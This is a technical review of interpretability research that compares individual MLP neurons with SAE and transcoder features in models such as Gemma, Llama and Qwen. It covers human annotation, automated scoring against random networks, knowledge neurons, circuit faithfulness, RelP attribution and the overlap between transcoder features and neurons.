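The other *SAEBench* tests gave mixed results. Small probes trained on SAE features from Gemma reached 0.846, compared with 0.827 for neurons and 0.798 for the random layer. SAE features did better at separating two correlated properties, such as gender and profession (0.170 against 0.041), but neurons did better in a test of whether a simple concept, such as a word's first letter, is split across several units. Neither did well when the researchers intervened on the units to try to change one attribute of an entity.

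### What the human annotator saw

One author classified 50 neurons from this Gemma layer and 50 units of each other kind in the same way, without knowing which kind each unit was.

| Unit | Surface pattern | Concept | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten largest activations | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

A surface pattern is something like the word "now", and a concept is something like the coast. By this count, neurons are about as interpretable as SAE features, but 72% of the neurons and 70% of the SAE features have no clear pattern. The table therefore supports both the claim that most neurons are uninterpretable and the claim that neurons are as interpretable as SAE features. These claims conflict only if one assumes that most SAE features are interpretable.

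With 50 units of each kind, the sampling error on the difference is about 18 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a sizeable advantage for either neurons or SAE features. Transcoder features did 26 points better than neurons, a gap that chance would not easily explain, though most of it came from surface patterns. Neurons would therefore have looked worse if transcoders had been the standard of comparison.

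The annotator may not have been fully blind to the type of unit. In a separate task with the same data, an annotator who had first practised on labelled examples correctly identified 86% of the neurons. For the other three kinds of unit, accuracy was 13% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The neurons were recognisable because their activations tended to be small and to vary a lot, not because of what the text was about. An annotator who recognised them could have judged them more strictly or more leniently than the other units.

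The study also counted a neuron as firing only when its activation was positive. A gated neuron with a clear meaning only on its negative side would therefore have looked uninterpretable to Ye's annotator. Shabalin and Piotrowski would count that negative side as a separate unit.

Neurons that resembled a transcoder feature were easier to label. Ye and colleagues compared the neurons' output vectors with those of the transcoder, then manually classified 50 neurons with a very close match and 50 without one. They found a recognisable pattern in 23 of the neurons with a very close match but only 9 of those without. Only 5.7% of the layer's neurons had a very close match, and 41% had no similar transcoder feature.

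### Why a random network scores well

Units in a network with random weights can have good explanations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models before and after replacing the learned weights with random ones. A language model judged whether marked tokens matched each feature's explanation. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the results for trained and random weights largely overlapped.

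The researchers also ran a control in which each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, and scores fell almost to chance. This suggests why the random models did well. A random network doesn't learn concepts, but it normally starts from the same vector each time it processes a given token. An SAE can therefore find a feature that responds to one particular word, and a language model can explain that feature correctly in a few words.

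Features from random models were more closely tied to single tokens than those from trained models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties, but this did not happen in random models. The gap between trained and random scores was also larger in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model. The similar scores in the largest model may therefore not hold for other models.

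A unit that responds to the word "now" is interpretable whether or not training produced it, so a high score for a random network doesn't mean that its explanations are wrong. But if neurons in a trained model score no higher than neurons in a random one, their score isn't evidence that the model learned to represent concepts in individual neurons. In Ye's study, the difference between the trained and random networks was only 0.031 on Gemma.

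Researchers can test whether the judge is using the explanation, which random weights can't show, by giving it explanations that belong to other units. Chen did this for 49 SAE features on ordinary text, with a commercial model as the simulator. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so nearly all of the score depended on the explanation.

Without such a check, the way researchers construct a test can give away the answers. On the website Neuronpedia, which publishes explanations and scores, one common test asks a language model whether marked tokens fit an explanation. The software usually marks more tokens in the inactive examples than in the active ones. Chen reconstructed the marks for 500 features in GPT-2 small and found that a rule that only counted them reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that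 read the explanations. Reaching that accuracy by counting required knowing how many tokens the software marks in inactive examples.

The test that Korznikov and colleagues used for their sparse model avoids one of these problems, because a judge who always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5. Their dense models all scored above 0.5, but perhaps no higher than an untrained network would. The sparse model scored much higher, at 0.866, so an untrained network could score well above 0.5 and still fall below it. Only a test on random weights would show how much of the sparse model's score comes from training.

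## Whether neurons account for behaviour: the unit measured and the attribution method

An accurate description of the text that activates a neuron is not enough to establish how the neuron affects the model's predictions. To find out, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model is running and measure how the predictions change. These experiments have produced some of the best evidence that individual neurons are interpretable, and have shown that some of the evidence against this came from measuring something other than neurons.

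### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the MLP neurons that BERT uses to recall facts. They gave the model sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer. They used this method because switching off BERT-base's 36,864 MLP neurons one at a time would have been slow.

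A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an activation changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages this rate while the activation rises in small steps from zero to its normal value, then multiplies the average by the total change in activation. Averaging matters because an activation's effect can level off. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4, and the output rises by 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 but stays flat after that. The gradient at 4 is zero, so the gradient alone would attribute no effect to the neuron. The average gradient over the whole path is 0.25, and 0.25 × 4 gives 1, which is how much the output falls when the neuron is switched off.

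The researchers kept neurons that scored highly on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, which left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers instead chose about four neurons per fact by activation alone, setting those to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%. A neuron can therefore fire strongly on a sentence and have almost no influence on the answer. Researchers who read only the text that activates a neuron would miss this.

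Two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. Some of the neurons may therefore relate more to capitals in general than to Dublin.

### Do these neurons store facts?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron also made plural words that were not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", less likely. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, though it appears more often with plural ones.

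Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They also found the effects of changing these neurons too weak to support the claim that they store knowledge. Suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. In an earlier evaluation on facts, edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

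They object mainly to the word "knowledge". The plural neuron still looks fairly interpretable, since it influenced plural words in general, and a label such as "words that go with plural nouns" would even cover "scattered".

*Darkness Visible* (2026) raises a more serious problem. In its replication on 20 prompts, eight neurons each ranked among the 20 most important for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper's explanation is that these neurons promote function words (such as "the") and that attention supplies the facts. The replication looked at 20 neurons in a single layer, whereas Dai and colleagues searched every layer and kept about four neurons, so the two results don't directly conflict. But a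 high attribution score clearly isn't enough to establish that a neuron stores a fact.

*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) also reports that knowledge neurons respond to unrelated facts, and argues that they must, because a model stores more facts than it has neurons. Yet *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found neurons that seem specific to one person or thing. For each of 200 well-known entities, it selected the neuron that responded most consistently across prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying that neuron's activation by a negative number made the model much worse at recalling facts about the entity, but hardly affected its recall of facts about others. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other models tested, so the choice of model seems to matter here.

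### Scoring a whole circuit

To test whether neurons can account for a whole behaviour, researchers look for a circuit that can perform a task without the rest of the model. Interventions on a few neurons don't show this. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) designed a widely used test based on subject–verb agreement in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. It has four sentence templates, and each sentence has a partner in which the relevant noun switches between singular and plural.

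| Sentence | Correct verb | Partner | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. That result seemed to confirm that neurons were a poor basis for circuits, but Arora and colleagues repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B and reached the opposite conclusion.

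They searched for circuits using 300 sentence pairs per template and tested them on 40 others. Their measure of performance, m, is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form (a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities). To test a circuit, they used mean ablation, which replaces the activation of every unit outside the circuit with that unit's average over the dataset. This removes what the unit would have contributed about a particular sentence but keeps its activation at a typical level.

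Two scores describe the result, with m averaged over the test sentences:

Faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Completeness = [m(everything except the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

"Nothing" means all the units are ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit intact and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 3.6 / 4 = 0.90, and completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05.

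These scores apply to one kind of unit at a time. When the units are MLP neurons, the attention blocks keep running, so a faithful circuit doesn't explain how the model moves information about the subject to the verb. A neuron counts as a separate unit at each position in the sentence.

### MLP outputs are not neurons

The largest improvement came from changing what counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues defined a neuron as any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity came before it. They built their circuits from the outputs of attention and MLP blocks and from the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to compare circuits made of MLP output coordinates with circuits made of the hidden activations inside the same MLP blocks. The circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller.

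This can happen, for example, in a block with two neurons. Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 5 for a plural subject and −5 for a singular one, which is possible in a gated MLP, and neuron 2 stays at 0. The neurons' output vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are the ordinary axes rotated by about 53 degrees. The MLP output is (3, 4) for plural subjects and (−3, −4) for singular ones. If half the subjects are plural, both neurons' activations and both coordinates of the output average to zero.

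A circuit made of neurons needs only neuron 1, while one made of output coordinates needs both coordinates. If the second circuit keeps only the first coordinate, mean ablation turns (3, 4) into (3, 0). A later layer that reads along neuron 1's output vector then receives a weaker signal, 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 instead of 5. A layer that reads along neuron 2's output vector receives 3 × −0.8 = −2.4 instead of 0, which looks like a signal from neuron 2.

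The problem grows with the number of dimensions. Llama's MLP output has 4,096 coordinates per layer. If a neuron's output vector were spread evenly over them, a circuit would need to keep 2,048 coordinates to preserve half of that one neuron's signal.

The same arithmetic would favour output coordinates if the model stored grammatical number in a single coordinate and spread it over many neurons. The 100-fold difference is therefore evidence about how Llama works, not just a consequence of the definitions. Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden activations do better because they form a privileged basis. They also found that hidden activations had more extreme attribution scores, so a few high-scoring units could account for more of the total effect.

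We learn little about MLP neurons from either the figure of 1,500 or the BERT study of apparent meanings that change between datasets. The two groups of researchers used the word "neuron" for different things.

### From integrated gradients to RelP

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with relevance patching (RelP), which they developed at the same time as another group. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a way to estimate the effect of replacing an activation without rerunning the model for every unit.

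RelP calculates gradients in a simplified version of the model that gives the same output as the original on the sentence being studied. The simplified version keeps the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and the sigmoid factor in each gated neuron fixed at their values on that sentence. A unit's score is its gradient in the simplified model times the change in its activation between the two sentences of a pair. The researchers use the simplified model only to choose the units, and they test the resulting circuit in the original.

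Normalisation layers show why this helps. They divide a vector by a measure of its own size, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged. Multiplying each coordinate by its ordinary gradient and adding up the results therefore gives about zero, even though the output depends entirely on those coordinates. Treating the divisor as a constant prevents this cancellation.

Gated neurons have the opposite problem. With the sigmoid factor fixed at s, a SwiGLU neuron's activation is s × g × u, where g and u are its two weighted inputs. If s = 1, g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 6. The gradient with respect to g is 2, so g gets a credit of 3 × 2 = 6. The gradient with respect to u is 3, so u also gets 6. The total is 12, twice the activation, so RelP halves both credits. Without this correction, credit would double at every gated MLP it passed back through, and ten of them would multiply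 it by 1,024.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and reruns the model. They used 100 prompts like "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by patching was 0.956 for RelP's estimates and 0.006 for estimates from a single ordinary gradient.

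In Llama, RelP found circuits of about 200 MLP neurons with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly the same size as circuits of SAE features. If anything, this comparison favoured the SAEs, because their circuits could include the SAE's entire reconstruction error as a single unit, which Marks and colleagues consider too coarse to compare fairly with a neuron. RelP also needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

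A better attribution method alone would not have made neuron circuits small, at least in Pythia-70M. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to the agreement tasks in that model, following the original set-up, neuron circuits became more faithful, but explaining half the performance still took about 1,500 neurons. RelP's advantage may also be limited to small units. On a benchmark of circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP had the same average error as an ordinary gradient method (0.08), while two versions of integrated gradients had errors of 0.10 and 0.16.

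### Beyond paired sentences and Llama

Pairs of nearly identical sentences make it easy to isolate grammatical number, but researchers can't construct such pairs for every behaviour. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the search without the partner sentences, measuring each activation's change from zero. MLP neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. This only partly tests whether the results hold on ordinary text, because the sentences came from the same four templates and the final evaluation still compared the same pairs of verbs.

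The results were similar in two other models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of hidden activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Using SAEs with about four times as many features didn't change the results much.

A circuit with few neurons can still have far too many connections to read. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in Llama, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit also contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

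### From Dallas to Austin

The clearest examples of interpretable neurons come from a multi-step task. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a set of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Earlier work at Anthropic had used a form of transcoder to find features for these steps in a different model.

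For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

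One neuron in layer 23 had a consistent role across the questions. Its automatic description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. By scaling this neuron alone, the researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

This is stronger evidence than an annotation alone, because the label predicted the effect of an intervention. But the 23 neurons are fewer than 9% of the 257, and the researchers chose them for their descriptions. They had also manually removed 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit they traced. The experiment shows that some neurons in the circuit have interpretable roles in this task, but not that most do. The researchers' follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automated the grouping and description of neurons and applied the method to the capitals task and to a larger model,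 Qwen3 32B.

### Useful on a task, but not necessarily monosemantic

A neuron can have a clear role in a task even when its description does not reveal that role. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For sums ending in 1, one neuron in layer 21 separated the right problems from the others almost perfectly. Given one random problem of each kind, its score is higher for the sum ending in 1 with probability 0.999. Its automatic description refers to the word "and" before lists and does not mention digits. For sums ending in 7, the second-best neuron's description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797, which hints at its role.

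These matches are unlikely to be an accident of searching through many neurons, because the same search for neurons that track remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 found nothing much better than chance.

The "and" neuron could have a bad description, or it could respond to several unrelated things, one of which matters for addition. We can't tell which from the circuit, because a circuit test measures only what a neuron does on the test's inputs, and those may leave out most of what activates it. For example, the neuron from the first section that responds to Korean text, citations, HTTP requests and English dialogue could be an essential and apparently monosemantic part of a small circuit if the task contained only Korean sentences. The agreement templates, which contain no lists, dates or computer code, are similarly narrow.

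*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that are important for addition. The model still solved 86% of the problems when every other MLP neuron in that layer was set to zero, compared with 95% normally. It used subsets of the same 28 neurons for calculations with months (16 neurons), weekdays (15) and hours (26). Some of these neurons respond to both numbers and weekdays, so a judge who labels neurons by topic would call them polysemantic, while a judge who labels them by function could say that they all perform addition.

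In other cases, no shared function is apparent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 rather than one dedicated to "red". Three such neurons can identify the colour together if their other meanings differ. For example, if one fires on red and glass, another on red and Tuesdays, and the third on red and tax law, only red will activate all three. A circuit of just these neurons would be very sparse, even though none of them would mean "red" by itself.

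## Neurons and learned features compared in the same model

Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the preference for learned features over neurons largely to learned features' higher automated scores, such as those reported in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025). They compared neurons with transcoder features from the same layers. To make the comparison fairer, they first split each gated neuron into two units and kept only the strongest neuron activations on each token.

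### One gated neuron, two units

In a gated neuron's activation, f(g) × u, the number g comes from the neuron's gate weights and u from its "up" weights. When g is large and positive, a GELU or Swish function returns almost exactly g, so the activation is close to g × u. That product is also a difference between two squares:

g × u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

Here u + g is the input multiplied by the sum of the two weight vectors (up + gate), and u − g is the input multiplied by their difference (up − gate). For inputs of a given length, the activation is therefore most positive along up + gate and most negative along the line of up − gate. Only the end of that line where g is positive counts, because a negative g closes the gate.

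As an example, take gate weights (1, 0), up weights (0, 1), a GELU and four inputs of equal length.

| Input | g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 8.99 |
| (4.24, 0) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | −8.99 |
| (−3, 3) | −3 | 3 | −0.01 |

The neuron adds 8.99v to the residual stream on the first input and −8.99v on the third, where v is its output vector. It therefore acts as two detectors that respond to different inputs and push the residual stream in opposite directions.

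The derivation assumes that g and u are about equally large. If u is much larger, the neuron is more sensitive to the gate direction than to the sum. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average input direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also describes gated neurons by their weight vectors, and sorts them into six classes according to which vectors are parallel or perpendicular.

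The other change, top-k thresholding, was made because a transcoder feature is exactly zero on most tokens, while a gated neuron almost never is. On each token, the researchers kept the k largest activations in the layer, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, (5, −4, 0.3, −0.2) becomes (5, −4, 0, 0). A fixed cutoff would not work across layers because the activations kept in Qwen 3 are about ten times larger in late layers than in early ones.

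After both changes, an MLP layer resembles a small transcoder, because each unit has one input direction and one output direction. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 of these units, while Google's published transcoders for the model have 262,144 features per layer.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features are close copies of these neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both had a cosine above 0.7 (0.6 in some analyses) with those of the same neuron. Such a match is very unlikely to happen by chance, since the best match among 20,480 random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space would typically have a cosine below 0.1.

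In 11 of 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up a larger share of the features active on a typical token in the late half of the layers than in the early half. The other two showed the reverse. The share ranged from 14% to 59% in the late half, with seven transcoders above 50%, and from 10% to 46% in the early half. In the first few layers of Gemma 3 4B, it was close to zero.

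The table shows one comparable series of transcoders for the Gemma 3 family, with averages over half of the layers.

| Model | Neuron features among all features, late half | Among active features, early half | Among active features, late half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |

The share among all features rises with model size, partly because larger models have more neurons to copy while the transcoders stay the same size. The share among active features has no steady trend across the later half of the layers as a whole. With the looser threshold of 0.6, however, it rises steadily with model size at the layer two-thirds of the way through each model, from 57.9% to 82.8%.

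Neuron features fire over ten times as often as other features on average, so they make up a much larger share of feature activity than of the number of features. They are still more selective than the neurons they resemble. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron.

### Why an earlier study found less overlap

Ye and colleagues made a similar comparison a year earlier and found that 3.2% of transcoder features (527 of 16,384) aligned with a neuron, while 66% resembled no neuron. Their criteria differed in several ways.

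| | Ye and colleagues | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
|---|---|---|
| Directions compared | Output only | Input and output |
| Minimum cosine | 0.9 | 0.7 or 0.6 |
| Negative side of a neuron | Not matched | Matched |
| What they counted | All features | All features, and active features |
| Layers | One middle layer of Gemma-2-2B | Early and late halves of each model |

The groups' results appear to conflict mostly because they counted different things. The 3.2% is a share of all features, and the comparable figures are 2.6% in the early half of Gemma 3 4B and 7.2% in the late half. If 3.2% of features fire ten times as often as the rest, they account for about 25% of the activity.

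The higher threshold also matters because transcoders recover even real units imperfectly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in their sparse model, where each MLP output is by construction a sum of eight neurons' output vectors. They trained a transcoder with the correct number of features and sparsity, but the cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and its best match averaged only 0.709. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore reject many features that correspond to real units, and even 0.7 would reject some.

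Ye's test is more lenient in one respect because it looks only at output directions, and a feature can write in nearly the same direction as a neuron but fire on different text. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined pairs of features and neurons whose output directions had a cosine of at least 0.8. They measured how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature fired, using the AUC, which is the probability that the activation is higher in a random case where the feature fires than in a random case where it doesn't (0.5 is chance). The median AUC was about 0.98 when the input directions also matched well, with a cosine between 0.7 and 0.85, but only about 0.61 when the input cosine was between 0.3 and 0.5.

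These criteria don't explain the whole gap. In the smallest transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 56% of the neurons had a feature with an output cosine of at least 0.9, counting both positive and negative cosines. The corresponding figure in Ye's study is 5.7%. Including negative cosines could at most roughly double Ye's figure, so much of the remaining difference must come from the model, the layer or the way the transcoder was trained.

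### Do the other features belong to the model?

Ye and colleagues suggested two explanations for the features that match no neuron. The transcoder might have split neurons into simpler parts, or it might have created features that the model doesn't use. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for evidence in repeated training runs, in the way outputs respond to small changes in the input, and in a known circuit for addition.

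For the first of these, they trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had one with similar input and output directions. Between 89% and 94% of neuron features recurred, depending on the size of the transcoder. About 9% of the other features recurred in the smallest transcoders, and about 1% in the largest, which had a million features.

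However, this result depends on the type of transcoder. Those pairs used the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features on each token. In a pair that used the JumpReLU design, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, about 67,000 features recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred without resembling a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. Google's published transcoders also use JumpReLU.

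Instability may also indicate incomplete training. In a TopK transcoder, the typical feature that matched no neuron still had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to its random starting direction, while neuron features had lost almost all resemblance to theirs. When the researchers started the features at neuron directions instead, the share with an input cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction. The number of neuron features in a transcoder therefore depends partly on its training.

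The test with small input changes uses the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. It can reveal that two layers produce the same output in different ways. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example based on absolute values, which also works with only two numbers. Suppose the original layer returns the absolute value of each input, and the input (1, 1) is very common in the training text. A transcoder might save effort by memorising that input with a single feature, which adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to both outputs. On (1, 1), both layers return (1, 1), but their Jacobians differ:

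| | Effect of x₁ on the two outputs | Effect of x₂ on the two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Memorising feature | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The cosine similarity between these two matrices is about 0.71, although the outputs are identical. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobian of the MLP and that of Google's transcoder. The neuron features alone achieved the same 0.3, while the remaining features alone achieved only about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the strongest neurons did better than the whole transcoder by 0.1 to 0.2.

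This measure may favour neurons. Olah argues that even a faithful transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly if the model uses superposition. When a feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian also contains traces of other features those neurons help represent. A method built from the original neurons reproduces some of these traces, which raises its score, while a transcoder that correctly isolates the feature omits them.

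*Arithmetic in the Wild* identified an addition circuit of 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. In a published transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream as these neurons. Of these features, 63 closely matched one of the neurons' output vectors. On sums of numbers from 1 to 99, the activations of the 63 features and their matched neurons had an average correlation of 0.78.

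| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that closely match neurons | 75.2% |

Removing the other 24 features alone had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But the fall to 30.6% required removing both groups, and removing the 63 close matches alone produced only 19 of the 64 points of that fall. The 24 features may carry a weaker copy of the same signal, which matters only when the stronger copy is gone. The experiment still connects the transcoder's features to neurons that matter for addition, though less clearly than the fall to 30.6% suggests.

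### Where neurons do worse

Neurons are much worse than transcoders at reproducing an MLP layer's output. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the squared error was larger than the output's variance, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

The researchers trained a linear correction that multiplies each layer's output by a matrix. In Gemma 3 4B and the other models tested, the correction brought the KL divergence (zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token) below that of the transcoders. The reconstruction error remained higher than the transcoders' error. The researchers concluded that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

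Another of their experiments supports this. They built a transcoder whose features could fire only when an assigned neuron was among the strongest in the layer. Compared with an ordinary transcoder of the same sparsity, it had a larger reconstruction error (0.221 against 0.195, as a fraction of the variance) but a smaller KL divergence (1.15 against 1.29). Lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee more accurate predictions.

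The advantage over transcoders is less clear, because the researchers report training only the correction, not the transcoders, to reduce the KL divergence. The correction also changes what the neurons do, since multiplying the MLP output by a matrix M has the same effect as replacing every neuron's output vector v with Mv. Each neuron still fires on the same text but adds a different vector to the residual stream.

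When the researchers looked for the single unit that best detected a concept, neurons outperformed transcoder features in all eight models. Across 113 classification tasks, on topics from sentiment to program code, average AUC ranged from 0.811 to 0.856 for neurons and from 0.762 to 0.845 for transcoder features, depending on the model. The gap ranged from 0.011 to 0.071.

Single transcoder features did better than single neurons on pairs of words such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, the researchers collected 1,600 examples of the pair and 1,600 examples with only one of its words in the relevant position. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the best transcoder feature. Using eight neurons raised the AUC to between 0.98 and 0.99. The paper also gives an overall mean of 0.988 for neurons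 but doesn't specify how many neurons this figure is for.

The researchers then took the unit that best detected each pair and looked at its strongest activation in ordinary web text. The text contained the right pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for almost none of the neurons. This is compatible with a high AUC, as an invented neuron shows:

| Text | Activation | Included in the test for "social security"? |
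|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | Yes |
| national security | 1 | Yes |
| social club | 0 | Yes |
| prime factors | 9 | No |

The neuron has an AUC of 1 because it always fires more strongly on "social security" than on the other examples in the test. In web text, however, it fires most strongly on "prime factors", so an annotator would give it a different label. Eight neurons can together identify a word pair even if each one also responds to many other pairs, as Gurnee's group had found for "social security" in a Pythia model.

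Word pairs are also rare in ordinary text. The least common ones in the study appear about three times per million tokens. A detector that found all three but also fired on 0.1% of other tokens would produce about 1,000 false alarms. This problem doesn't show up in a test set where half the examples contain the pair.

The transcoders' advantage over neurons depends on how the transcoders were trained. On Qwen 3 4B, one type of transcoder matched the right pair 21.7% of the time and another only 2.6%, although their AUCs were similar. Neurons in that model matched the right pair 0.6% of the time. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons in the routed experts did so 20.1% of the time, which suggests that when a layer has many more neurons, some of them can be specific to particular pairs.

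All of these comparisons use automated measures, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did no systematic evaluation with human judges. When scored by their language-model judge, neurons were harder to interpret outside the strongest activations, but *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports the same problem for many SAE features.

### When several neurons mean "red"

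Some neurons remain polysemantic even when they fire strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined what else activates the three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that respond to the Russian word for "red".

| Neuron | Activation on the Russian word | What else activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | 8.00 | Various colours and the word "color" |
| 5039 | 5.31 | "Red", "transparent", "display", "visibility" |
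| 10102 | 1.40 | Similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" |

One of the researchers' own transcoders had features that fired only on "red". The output direction of one such feature was roughly 0.49 times that of neuron 5039, plus 0.40 times that of neuron 7405, plus smaller amounts of neuron 10102 and a fourth neuron. This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the feature's direction, compared with 0.58 for neuron 5039 alone. The transcoder seems to have combined several polysemantic neurons into one clearer feature, as Ye's more optimistic explanation would suggest.

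For the same layer, however, the circuit from Google's transcoder contained only features that matched the three neurons, and one of those features mixed "red" and "transparent" in the same way as neuron 5039. A researcher could therefore find a dedicated "red" feature with one transcoder and not with another.

Neuron 5039 is probably not a rare exception. The researchers took 50 random neurons from the layer and sorted each neuron's strong activations into 16 clusters, according to which other neurons were active at the same time. Given examples from two clusters of the same neuron, a language model assigned a new example to the right cluster 93% of the time. In some cases the clusters could still be different aspects of a single concept, since the model only had to tell them apart.

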